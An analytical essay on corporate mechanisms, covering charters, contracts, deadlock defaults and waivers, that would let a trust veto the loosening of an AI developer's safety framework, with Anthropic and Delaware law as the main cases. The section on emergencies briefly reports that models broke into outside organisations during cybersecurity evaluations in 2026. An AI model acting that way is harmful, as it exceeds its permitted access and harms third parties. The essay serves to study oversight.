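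The agreement is therefore no longer secret, which removes part of the objection that loops raised earlier that month. The drafters' summary leaves several questions that a reader should check against the exhibit:

- How much stock must an enforcing group hold, and for how long?
- Can anyone outside the company and its stockholders sue?
- When are trustees personally liable, and who pays their legal costs?
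- Who appoints new trustees if all the seats become vacant?

The second agreement that loops wanted Anthropic to publish was a voting agreement that might restrict how the trust chooses directors. Rijo lists a stockholders' agreement among the filing's exhibits but no document called a voting agreement, so the filing may not show whether such a restriction exists.

The prospectus revealed a consent right that limits the trust. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors directly but can appoint or remove a fourth only if the board's nominating committee agrees. The article predicted that the founders would control that committee. If they do, they can veto the trust's choice for the seat that would give it a majority. The two sides may still agree on a fourth director, but the consent requirement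 makes the trust's influence over the safety policy weaker than its four seats suggest.

### A specimen clause for a safety framework

A developer that wanted both its board and a trust to consent could adapt the trust-law model as follows:

A consent-to-amend clause could provide that a change loosening an AI developer's safety framework has no effect until the company's board and a trust have each approved its exact text in writing. The trust would use its own judgement and could refuse a change that a reasonable board could make. Silence would not count as approval. Loosening would include any exception, interpretation, replacement or expiry with substantially the same effect, and an arbitrator named in advance would settle disputes about this within 14 days. An approval would lapse if the company withheld information that would probably have changed the decision. The company could not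 appoint, pay or remove the trust's members except as the trust had agreed in writing. Changing any of these terms would require the same written approval from both bodies, and the trust could enforce them in court at the company's expense.

| Phrase | What it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| "has no effect until" | Management adopts the change first and leaves the trust to seek a reversal |
| "exact text" | The trust approves a summary, and the company publishes something weaker |
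| "use its own judgement" | A court limits the trust to refusing irrational changes |
| "Silence is not approval" | The company waits for a busy or understaffed trust to miss a deadline |
| "exception, interpretation, replacement or expiry" | The company weakens a safeguard without amending the text |
| "withheld information" | Management wins approval by hiding a failed test |
| "appoint, pay or remove" | Management replaces trustees who refuse |
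| "these clauses" | The board deletes the consent rule and then loosens the framework alone |
| "in court at the company's expense" | The trust has a veto on paper but no right or money to defend it |

Clause 1 would have required the trust's approval for Anthropic's May 2025 footnote excluding theft by sophisticated insiders, because the footnote loosened a safeguard. The clause would also have applied to the longer testing interval of October 2024. Anthropic would have had to persuade the trustees that testing less often was safer, which seems a reasonable requirement if they had the expertise to assess the argument.

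Clause 4 could lead to arguments about which information would have mattered, and the arbitrator in clause 3 could be captured too. Clause 5 lets the trust protect its independence but gives nobody a way to remove trustees who abuse their position, so the trust's deed would need to provide one.

### Why a trust cannot bind the company by itself

A trust deed governs the property in the trust and the trustees who manage it. A settlor who puts property in trust cannot later change the terms unless the deed or the law allows it. A company that publishes a safety framework transfers no property, and its board can ordinarily replace the framework at any time. Copying the specimen clause into a voluntary policy would therefore not be enough, because the board could ignore clause 6 as easily as any other clause.

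HeadTopics reported that the main property in Anthropic's trust is one Class T share, which the trustees cannot sell. The trust deed could require them to use the share's voting power to remove any director they had elected who voted to loosen the safety policy after the trustees had refused consent. That threat might deter directors, but the looser policy would stay in force unless the new directors reversed it.

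A company's charter can give a refusal to consent direct legal force. Delaware law lets a charter limit the board's powers and make a provision depend on outside facts, such as whether a named trust has consented in writing. A court can treat a board decision that violates the charter as void. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter already required the company to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, as loops noted. Anthropic could extend that provision to changes in its safety framework and require the trust's consent instead of notice.

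The other possibility is a contract. Since August 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to promise a stockholder that it will not take specified actions without the consent of a named person or body. The trust is a stockholder, so Anthropic could apparently make such a promise to it. But if Anthropic broke the promise, the trustees might struggle to prove any damages, because the trust's stock has no economic rights. The contract should therefore entitle them to a court order stopping the change.

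## What happens when the bodies deadlock

Even an enforceable right of consent doesn't determine which policy applies when the bodies fail to agree. That policy is called the *reversion point*. The earlier examples assumed that the old framework stays in force, but a developer could instead have its framework expire on a fixed date or halt new releases during a dispute. The reversion point matters even when the bodies do agree, because each one compares a proposal with what it would get by refusing.

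### How the reversion point shapes the bargain

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who wants to spend as much as possible and proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. For example, if a highway department offers to replace an old bridge, voters will accept a much more expensive replacement when the old bridge is falling down than when it is sound, even though the old bridge's condition does not change which new bridge would serve them best.

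If every tax needs voters' approval, a "no" vote leaves them with no service at all, and the official can threaten them with that. Voters can therefore be better off if the official may levy some tax without asking them.

Oregon's school budgets worked this way. Voters in each district approved or rejected a proposed budget, and in many districts the fallback was too small to run the schools. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) reports that some schools closed for several months after voters rejected budgets. Even so, voters often rejected the first proposal. In 1971, 69 of 111 districts passed a budget on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and four on the fourth.

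In 1987 Oregon raised the fallback to at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

The three-body example gives similar results. The board's ideal point is 4, the committee's is 6, the outside party's is 8, and the current framework is at 7. The table shows the resulting policy under four default rules.

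| If the bodies disagree | Board proposes; committee must consent | Board proposes; committee and outside party must consent | Outside party proposes; board and committee must consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The framework lapses to a weak default (2) | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| The old text continues (7) | 5 | Stays at 7 | Stays at 7 |
| New deployment halts (9) | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| All deployment halts (10) | 4 | 6 | 8 |

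If the framework lapses to 2 when the bodies deadlock, the committee and the outside party would both prefer 4, which is the board's ideal policy. The board therefore gets 4 whoever else has a veto.

A halt can help the board too. The committee is one point away from the old text but three points away from a default of 9, so it will accept anything down to 3 to avoid the halt. The board can then have 4 instead of 5. The outside party is equally far from 7 and 9, so it still refuses anything below 7, but it would accept 6 to avoid a default of 10. A harsh default in either direction strengthens the proposer because it makes the result of refusing worse for everyone else.

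This assumes that the outside party dislikes excessive strictness as much as excessive laxity. If it were content with a halt, it would have no reason to compromise. It also assumes that only the board can make proposals. A halt at 9 hurts the board most, and an outside party that could make proposals could use that to get a policy at 8. A developer that wants a halt as its default should therefore let the other bodies make proposals.

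### Choosing a default for a safety policy

| Default | Who gains from delay | A model awaiting release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old text continues | Anyone who prefers the old text to the likely compromise | The developer can release it if it meets the old text |
| Stricter text applies | Those who want more safeguards, and the developer's rivals | It waits until it meets the stricter text or the bodies agree |
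| Framework expires | Those who want fewer safeguards, usually management | The developer can release it under whatever weak rules remain |
| Interim rule applies | Anyone who prefers the interim rule to the likely compromise | It depends on the rule, which might allow release to a few testers |
| Tie-breaker decides | Nobody for long, if the tie-breaker has a deadline | It waits for the decision |

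When the bodies deadlock over a proposal to loosen the policy, the natural default is to keep the old text. Management wants the change, so delay hurts management and gives it a reason to produce evidence quickly. This default works less well for a proposal to tighten the policy. If models have become more capable and the old safeguards no longer suffice, a board that dislikes new safeguards can block them by prolonging the discussion.

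A developer could set one default for deadlocks over tightening the policy and another for deadlocks over loosening it. For example, if the trust proposed a stricter rule and the board refused, the rule might apply for 60 days while a neutral person decided the dispute. Without that decision, the trust could keep any stricter rule in force by proposing it again every 60 days.

Letting disputed provisions expire is the worst default for a framework that mainly restrains the developer. Switzerland uses this default when the two chambers of its parliament disagree about the government's programme or financial plan. A conciliation committee proposes a compromise on each difference, and if that compromise fails, the disputed provision lapses, according to Lawbrary's *Federal Act on the Federal Assembly*. This stops one chamber from imposing a plan on the other, but in a safety framework it would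 let a board delete any safeguard by refusing to compromise on it.

An *interim rule* is a compromise that the bodies agree on before any dispute arises. It can spare everyone a harsh default, but it may become permanent. In the example with all three vetoes, any interim rule between 4 and 8 would last indefinitely, because every possible change would face an objection from at least one body. The bodies should therefore negotiate an interim rule as carefully as the policy it replaces.

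### The German conciliation committee

Germany uses a tie-breaker when an employer and a works council disagree about certain matters that need the council's consent, such as working hours. Under the Works Constitution Act (Federal Ministry of Justice translation), each side appoints the same number of members to a conciliation committee, and both must agree on an independent chair. If they cannot agree, the labour court appoints one.

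The members first vote without the chair. If they tie, they resume the discussion and vote again with the chair. Where the law makes the committee's decision binding, either side can start the process alone, and if the other refuses to take part, the chair and the members who attend can decide without it. The employer pays the costs. A side that thinks the committee exceeded its powers has two weeks to go to court.

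An expired agreement on such matters still applies until a new one replaces it. This protects employees from an employer who waits for the agreement to run out, and it gives both sides a reason to call the committee.

The chair has a great deal of influence. If one side wants 4 and the other wants 8, the chair can probably get a result near the number they prefer, whether that is 6 or 4.5. Both sides know this, so they may settle close to the chair's view without a vote. If an AI developer adopted this model, its bodies would lose their power to keep the old framework in force by refusing consent, so they would no longer have true vetoes. The developer would also have to ensure that management did not choose the chair.

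A weaker design would let the committee recommend but not decide. Germany has a committee of this kind to mediate between the Bundestag, its lower house, and the upper house. According to the Bundestag, the committee can propose amending a bill, withdrawing it or leaving it unchanged, but the Bundestag must vote again on an amendment or a withdrawal. Under this design, each body keeps its veto, so deadlock is still possible.

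### The US Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces American campaign finance law, has six members and no tie-breaker. No more than three members may belong to one party, and the commission needs four votes to act on an enforcement case, make a rule or issue formal advice. Decisions therefore usually need support from both parties (Garrett, 2025, *Federal Election Commission*). If fewer than four members vote to investigate a complaint, the investigation does not go ahead, so deadlock favours the accused.

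The best available figures come from *Supplemental Responses*, a reply by Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor to questions from Congress. They cover 451 cases that the commissioners considered in closed meetings after 1 April 2019 and finished by May 2023. In 289 of these cases (64%), at least one vote ended with neither side reaching four commissioners. In 64 cases (14%), every vote ended that way except those to close the file.

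The three men, all Republican commissioners, thought these numbers exaggerated the problem. Commissioners sometimes propose motions they expect to lose, and cases without disagreement seldom reach a meeting. Adding 168 cases that the commission settled without a meeting reduces the shares to 46.7% and 10.3%. Complete deadlock was therefore uncommon, but the figures count trivial and important cases equally. Two other commissioners, Petersen and Hunter, noted in an attachment to an earlier FEC response to Congress that such results vary widely with the method, the period and the types of votes studied.

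A failed vote can also leave people unsure what the commission has decided. In a statement published by the FEC (2022), Commissioner Ellen Weintraub argued that a split vote on enforcement does not dismiss a case, because dismissal requires a separate majority vote. She criticised a federal appeals court for confusing the two and for "deadlock deference", in which judges defer to the commissioners who blocked action as if they had spoken for the whole commission. An AI developer could avoid a similar dispute by stating in its framework that a failed vote neither approves a change nor settles whether an existing practice breaks the rules.

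The four-vote rule also blocked deregulation, but only until one party gained a fourth vote. After more than a decade of frequent deadlock, one Democrat began voting with the three Republicans to relax limits on raising and spending money, according to a press report quoted in AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (2024). At an AI company with a similar rule, management would need to persuade only one trustee from the opposing side.

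#### When the seats are empty

Vacancies have since left the commission unable to act, because it needs four votes however many members it has. Three Republicans resigned during 2025, and President Trump removed Weintraub, who disputes his power to do so. The commission lost its quorum at the end of April 2025, and only two members remain. Its backlog of enforcement cases grew from 154 to 307 in the year to October 2026, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026). It imposed about $1 million in civil penalties in the year before it lost its quorum and none afterwards.

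By December 2026, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) had gone 19 months without a meeting to consider possible violations, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months* reports that the five-year period for seeking civil penalties in court was nearly over in 95 cases, so the chance to seek penalties could expire without a vote. A former FEC lawyer told CBS News that the standstill had led to "more boundary-pushing". The commission also could not advise a member of Congress who asked whether she could pay for childcare with campaign money.

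Before the commission first lost its quorum in 2008, it adopted an interim rule, Directive 10, for operating with fewer than four members. Staff can still publish financial reports and answer questions, but the commission cannot take actions that legally require four votes.

If a trust at an AI developer lost its quorum, it could neither consent to loosening the safety framework nor order an outside review. Management would have a reason to want the seats filled when it needed that consent, but it might welcome a vacancy that prevented a review. The developer could name substitutes in advance to serve automatically until the trust chose new members.

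### Delaware's court-appointed custodians

Under Delaware law, when a company's board deadlocks, a stockholder can ask a court to appoint a *custodian*, a person who temporarily takes over some or all of the board's powers. The deadlock must be harming the business or threatening it with irreparable injury, and the stockholders must be unable to end it, according to Morris James' *Chancery Denies Motion Seeking Appointment of a Receiver*. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Custodians* (2022) adds that courts also generally expect that the deadlock has lasted a significant time and that milder measures would not work.

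The best-known recent corporate deadlock was between Philip Shawe and Elizabeth Elting, the two founders who ran TransPerfect, a profitable translation company. Each refused consent on one matter to win concessions on another. New York Business Divorce's *Locked in Corporate Hell* (2015) calls this "mutual hostaging". The disputes covered hiring, firing, acquisitions and payments to the owners. Bodies that must consent to safety policy changes could do the same, so a developer should forbid them to make consent conditional on unrelated demands.

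The court refused to appoint an interim custodian in December 2014. In August 2015 it ordered a custodian to sell the company, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the order in February 2017 by four votes to one (Potter Anderson, *Shawe v. Elting*). A year later the court approved a sale to Shawe, one of the two quarrelling founders (Fox Rothschild, *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc*, 2018). The Supreme Court affirmed the sale in May 2018, almost three and a half years after the lower court had refused to appoint an interim custodian.

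Appointing a custodian would rarely suit a dispute over a safety framework. If the trust refuses a change that the board wants, the directors are not divided, so the law on board deadlock probably does not apply. A custodian's usual task is to keep the business running, which could favour releasing a model. The process also takes longer than the six weeks that Amodei called a substantial delay.

For close corporations, which have few shareholders and no public listing, Delaware courts can appoint a provisional director instead of a custodian, according to FindLaw's *Appointment of custodian for close corporation*. The provisional director adds a tie-breaking vote without displacing the board. A listed developer could not use this law, but it could arrange something similar by contract.

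### Emergencies and temporary waivers

Following the framework would sometimes be dangerous. In 2026, for example, models broke into outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. If this happened to a developer whose framework requires such evaluations every few months, it could have to either repeat a dangerous test or break its own rule. Waiting weeks for every body to approve an amendment would make little sense.

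A developer can prepare for this by allowing temporary waivers, which suspend a requirement without changing the text. Tightening a requirement carries less risk of abuse, so any one body could do it immediately for a short period. Loosening one should require approval from at least two people from different bodies, such as the safety officer and a trustee, with deputies available at all hours.

Suppose a waiver lasts 14 days. If the board alone could renew it, 26 renewals would cover almost a year, and the board would in effect have amended the framework. Any renewal should therefore require the same consents as an amendment. The framework should also prevent the board from letting a waiver lapse and declaring the same emergency again the next day.

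The policy that applies after the waiver ends matters just as much. Suppose the board uses an emergency to move the framework from 7 to 4, its ideal policy. If 4 becomes the reversion point, the board can keep it indefinitely by refusing every change. If the framework instead returns to 7, the board has to negotiate again.

Automatic expiry protects less if people come to rely on what the waiver allowed. A hospital might build its work around a model released under looser rules. Returning to the old text would then be a harsh default, and the board could tell the trustees to extend the waiver or cut the hospital off from the model. Romer and Rosenthal warned of a similar effect from "sunset" laws, which end public programmes unless legislators renew them. Agencies may gain power over their budgets because legislators are unwilling to let an important programme end. Waivers should therefore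 exclude steps that are hard to reverse, above all publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers needed to run a copy of it.

Exceptions also tend to grow. Anthropic's exception to its implied promise to pause, for example, grew between the first and second versions of its policy. Temporary measures can outlast their purpose, too. The British government still adjusts public spending in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland using a formula it introduced in 1978 as a temporary measure.

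A later review can limit this growth if the developer publishes each waiver with its reasons and an outside reviewer checks whether the emergency was real. The review would come too late to stop a particular misuse, but the developer could agree in advance that a finding of no real emergency would suspend management's power to request waivers for a year. The trust could still start any that were needed. Repeated waivers of the same requirement would suggest that the requirement is wrong, and the bodies should then decide whether to amend it.

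## Protecting the consent rule itself

If a board can repeal the clause that gives the other bodies their vetoes, it can escape those vetoes without inventing an emergency. Suppose a framework requires the trust's consent to any loosening, but the board alone can amend the framework. The board could delete the consent clause on Monday and loosen the safeguards on Tuesday without asking the trust. In the earlier bribery example, winning over all three bodies cost 28. If the board can delete the consent clause, a buyer needs to bribe only the board, for 5.

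The United States Constitution may have this weakness. Article V guarantees that no state will lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but it does not expressly protect that guarantee from amendment. Legal scholars therefore disagree about whether an ordinary amendment could remove the guarantee and a later one could then take away a state's senators.

### Can an amendment clause govern itself?

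The obvious fix is to make the consent clause cover changes to itself. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in *On Law and Justice* (1958) that such a clause makes no logical sense. His example was section 88 of the Danish constitution, which requires two successive parliaments and a referendum to approve an amendment.

Ross thought that a rule referring to itself had no real meaning. He also saw a contradiction in using an amendment rule to replace itself. Suppose section 88 allows amendments only by procedure A, and Denmark uses procedure A to adopt a new section 88 that allows them only by procedure B. The new rule gets its authority from the old one but contradicts it, and a valid conclusion cannot contradict its premise. Ross later suggested that an unwritten rule must underlie section 88. Under that rule, people must obey the authority that section 88 creates until that authority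 names a successor, and then obey the successor.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in "Self-Referring Laws" (1964). He agreed that a rule only about itself would be empty, but argued that an amendment clause also covers every other part of the constitution, so people know what it requires and can apply the same procedure to the clause itself. Dating the rules removes the contradiction, because only procedure A is valid before the change and only procedure B is valid afterwards.

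Hart's view fits legal practice better, since countries do use their amendment rules to change those same rules. It also means that a consent clause is only as secure as the procedure for changing it.

### Canada's unanimity rule

Since 1982, most major amendments to Canada's constitution have needed the consent of the federal Parliament and of at least seven of the ten provinces, together containing at least half the population. Changing the amendment procedure itself, including this unanimity requirement, needs the consent of all ten provinces. Seven provinces therefore could not lower the threshold to six without the other three.

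Requiring unanimity also makes justified changes harder to pass. If each province independently had a 90% chance of approving a justified change, at least seven would approve about 99% of the time, ignoring the population requirement, but all ten would approve only 35% of the time. In 1987 Canada's leaders agreed on the Meech Lake Accord, parts of which needed unanimity. It lapsed in June 1990 because Manitoba and Newfoundland had not approved it by the deadline.

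Canada's Supreme Court has also stopped the federal government from getting around the rule. In 2014 the government argued that the Senate could be abolished with the consent of seven provinces. The court held that all ten had to consent, because the Senate has a role in amending the constitution and abolishing it would change the amending procedure. An AI developer's consent rule should similarly treat dissolving the trust as a change to the rule.

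A law that Parliament passed in 1996 is much less secure, because it is an ordinary statute that Parliament can repeal by simple majority. It forbids federal ministers to propose most amendments until particular provinces and regions agree, which in effect gives Quebec, Ontario and British Columbia a veto each.

### Where a company can put the rule

A company can also put a consent rule in several places, and who can change the rule depends on where it is. The table lists these places roughly from weakest to strongest for a company incorporated in Delaware.

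| Location | Who can change it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Usually the board or management | They can delete the rule before loosening the framework |
| Board resolution | A majority of the board | A later resolution can replace it |
| Bylaw | Stockholders, and usually the board | A court may reject a bylaw that takes decisions away from the board |
| Contract | The company and the other party together | The other party may agree to end it |
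| Charter | The board and stockholders with a majority of the votes, plus any other votes required | A few founders may hold most of the votes |
| Statute | The legislature | The company cannot create it, and politicians can weaken it |

The best place for the consent rule depends on who holds the votes. At Anthropic, four directors and the founders, with their 50.1% share, could together change a charter clause that had no special protection. A contract with an independent trust might be safer, because ending it would require the trust's agreement. OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general is also a contract that the company cannot end alone, so it may be harder to change than many charters.

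#### Protections under Delaware law

A board committee's veto is poorly protected, because a majority of the board can ordinarily dissolve the committee. The board must propose any change to the charter, and stockholders must then approve it. Stockholders cannot start the process, so directors who oppose a change can stop it before any vote.

Delaware law adds two protections. If an amendment would harm the powers or special rights of one class of shares, the holders of that class must approve it in a separate vote. If the charter requires a supermajority for a decision, removing that requirement takes the same supermajority. For example, if a charter required six of seven directors to approve a looser safety policy, four directors could not remove the requirement.

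The supermajority protection does not clearly cover a clause that requires an outsider's consent. A developer could solve this by attaching the consent right to a special class of shares held only by its trust. Any amendment that weakened the right would then need that class's separate approval, which only the trust could give.

A merger can defeat the class vote. In 1989 a Delaware court held that preferred stockholders of Warner Communications had no separate vote on a merger that would replace their shares with less favourable ones, because the charter gave them a vote on harmful amendments but did not mention mergers. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court reached the opposite result for Avatex, whose charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Any company that gives its trust a veto should include similar words.

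#### Consent by contract and the *Moelis* case

In February 2024, a ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery made it uncertain whether a Delaware company could give someone a broad veto by contract. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it promised its founder, Ken Moelis, that it would not take eighteen kinds of action without his written approval. A pension fund that held stock in the company sued in 2023. The court held that the approval rights were invalid because together they took the running of the company away from the board. The judge noted that the company could have put most of these rights in its charter instead.

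Delaware's legislature responded with section 122(18) of its corporation law, which took effect in August 2024 and expressly allows companies to make such promises to current or future stockholders. The board decides what the company must receive in return. The new section did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the *Moelis* case continued under the old rules.

In January 2026 the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision because the pension fund had sued too late. The court reasoned that the approval rights were at most voidable, meaning they stood unless someone challenged them in time. It did not decide whether the rights had been lawful. That question matters less for new contracts, because section 122(18) applies to them.

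Under the section, a promise is unenforceable to the extent that it conflicts with the company's charter, so a board and a friendly majority of stockholders might defeat it by amending the charter. The contract should also forbid the company from proposing such an amendment without the trust's consent. Directors still owe fiduciary duties, and stockholders could challenge a board that signed or used such a contract disloyally.

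### How Anthropic protects its trust

Anthropic's charter entrenches the trust's power to elect directors. The trust has no veto over the safety policy, but a developer might protect such a veto in the same way.

#### The rules before the listing

In 2024, the newsletter ailabwatch published the charter's thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could approve a change to the trust's powers in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025.

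| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All voting stockholders together | 75% of votes | 85% of votes |
| Founders and investors voting separately | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |

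The trust's own share did not count towards these totals. At least 75% of the board also had to agree, which meant four directors on a board of five, so any two could block a change. Because the trust was due to elect three of the five, the board requirement could have protected it well against charter changes. But ailabwatch warned that the company or its stockholders might still weaken the trust through the trust agreement, a separate document that was then secret.

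The amendment article was subject to the same thresholds. As in Canada, nobody could lower the requirements first and use the easier procedure afterwards.

It was less clear whether the trustees also had a veto. Anthropic said that large enough supermajorities could act without their consent. But ailabwatch found another clause that seemed to stop the company from weakening the position of whoever held the trust's share while that share existed, though it suspected it had misread the clause. Delaware's class-vote rule might also have required the trust to approve any amendment that harmed its share, unless the charter gave stockholders another way to remove the trust's powers.

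#### What changed in 2026

Preferred stock usually turns into common stock when a company goes public, so Anthropic could not have kept the founder-and-investor route unchanged. In September 2026 it asked stockholders to approve the founders' Class F share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

Issuing new shares can make an existing voting threshold much weaker. If an 85% rule applied to general votes today, the founders would already hold 50.1% of the votes and need another 34.9 percentage points. They could get these from 70% of the votes held by Class A stockholders, who include the founders. A 75% rule would need only about half of the Class A votes. A developer should therefore require its trust's consent before it issues shares that could change who reaches a threshold.

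The earlier charter offered some protection of this kind by giving the trust five days to intervene before Anthropic sold or transferred stock with at least half the voting power. ailabwatch would have preferred a 2% threshold but did not know how much that would cost the company. Five days is also very little time for trustees to understand a large deal and go to court.

#### Founders, employees and the trust since the listing

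Anthropic also created Class E shares for employees. According to its prospectus, co-founders cannot receive these shares, which give holders no economic rights and a vote only on "certain limited matters". According to Mowshowitz's analysis of the prospectus on the blog thezvi, employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, it has no veto over some changes to its own powers. HeadTopics instead named a majority of voting shareholders as the founders' partners. The two accounts may describe separate powers, or one may be inaccurate. Anyone relying on the trust's protection should check three points in the charter and the trust agreement:

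- What share of the founders, the employee votes and the Class A votes is necessary, and for which changes?
- Must the trustees or a supermajority of the board also agree?
- Does changing these requirements take the same votes?

The board's role could matter most, because if the founders and employees can act only by amending the charter, a majority of the board must first propose the amendment. The founders choose three of the seven directors, so they would need at least one of the trust's directors to agree. But if the charter already lets founders and employees vote to cancel the trust's share, they may not need the board.

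Employees could be a check on the founders here. Those with Class E votes have promised some of their wealth to charity, which may make them care less about the share price than colleagues who pledged nothing. But the most votes go to those with the largest fortunes to pledge, who are probably early employees close to the founders. OpenAI's staff also supported Altman in November 2023, so it isn't safe to assume that employees would defend a trust against a popular chief executive.

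The founders' share ends once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Libnanews, summarising the final prospectus, adds a further 450 days before Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. If both are right, the founders could keep their majority for about a year and a half after their number first fell to two. Dissolving the company that holds the share can also end the arrangement.

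The employee shares expire with the founders' share, thezvi reports, but the trust's share has no expiry date. Once the employee and founder shares expire, Class A stockholders would elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, and the board would split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, The Standard notes. Staggered terms make it harder for a new investor to replace the board quickly, but they could also make it harder to remove directors who had stopped caring about safety.

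The trust would probably be more secure after the founders left, because the people best placed to overrule it would have lost their special votes. Until then, its powers partly depend on the founders' restraint. A developer that wanted a more secure consent rule could give the trust's share the right to refuse a looser safety policy, and exempt that right from any vote by founders and employees.

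### How hard repeal should be

There is a good argument for letting someone overrule a trust, because trustees could become incompetent or use their veto to damage a company they disliked. Anthropic called its stockholder supermajorities a "failsafe". Without such a limit, a trust could block every correction. If people cannot amend a document, they may replace all of it, as happened with the Articles of Confederation.

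Changes to Anthropic's early charters are a milder example of why flexibility can help. The first version, from 2021, committed the company to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions changed this to "the long term benefit of humanity" (Willison, 2026). The new wording seems at least as suitable for a company worried about catastrophic risk, and a ban on amendments would have prevented the change.

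A developer could allow the consent rule to be repealed but make the process slow and public. It might let the board and the trust repeal the rule together, or let 85% of stockholders repeal it without the trust by voting to do so twice, a year apart. The year between votes would give employees, customers and governments time to respond. It would also keep a harmful trustee in place longer, so the company would need a faster way to remove individual trustees for proven misconduct.

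An expiry date is more dangerous, because a board that disliked the consent rule could wait for it to lapse. A scheduled review without automatic expiry would also let the bodies improve the rule, but would leave it in force if they disagreed.

Strong protection would not necessarily deter investors. Anthropic's prospectus warned that Class A holders would generally be unable to affect any vote, yet investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. But those investors were accepting the founders' control, and they might be less willing to accept a trust that could stop the company from releasing a profitable model.

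### Ways around a protected rule

Even if nobody can repeal the consent rule, a company may find ways to avoid it. Each countermeasure has a cost.

| Route | Countermeasure | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpret a safeguard more loosely | Let an arbitrator decide disputed readings within days | Frequent disputes slow routine work |
| Publish a replacement framework | Apply the consent rule to any document that takes over a safeguard | The company finds it harder to simplify its policies |
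| Move the work to an affiliate | Bind every company under common control and anyone who receives the model | Some partners may refuse the terms |
| Replace the people who refuse | Require the body's consent to new rules on membership, terms and pay | Poor members are harder to remove |
| Ignore the refusal | Give a named party the right and the money to sue | Weak lawsuits may delay good releases |

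#### Replacement documents

If a consent rule covers only the document called "Responsible Scaling Policy", the board could leave that document unchanged, stop applying it to new models, and write weaker rules for them in a "Deployment Standard". A better clause would list the protected safeguards and require consent before the company weakens any of them, whatever document they appear in. The company would have to update this list as its models changed, and the trustees would have to approve the removal of outdated entries.

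#### Affiliates and mergers

A rule that binds only the parent company may not bind a subsidiary that trains the next model. A developer could also license its model to a partner with looser rules, or merge into a company whose charter gives the trust no rights. The rule should cover all of these transfers, but too broad a definition could include ordinary business, such as Anthropic selling access to Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. If every new data centre counted as a transfer, the trustees would spend most of their time on routine contracts. They could instead approve standard terms once and review only partners who wanted exceptions.

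#### Plain breach

A company might break the rule openly and wait for someone to object. A court can then stop the company only if somebody has the right to sue, and it is uncertain whether Anthropic's trustees do.

A court order also has to come in time. Suppose the board loosens its policy on Friday and publishes a model's weights on Saturday. By Monday thousands of people may have copies, and no judge can recall them. The company could promise to give the trust at least ten days' notice before any release that relies on a disputed change, so that the trust could ask a court to stop it. This would delay some harmless releases, but the company could limit the delays by exempting releases it can easily reverse, such as access through its own servers.

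Laws against misleading public statements provide a weaker backup. If a listed company tells investors that its trust must consent to a looser policy and then ignores the trust, it may face claims that it misled them. SB 53 also forbids large developers in California from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks. These laws could lead to penalties or damages, but they might not restore the old safeguards, and a developer that expected to earn enough from a release under the looser policy might decide to pay.
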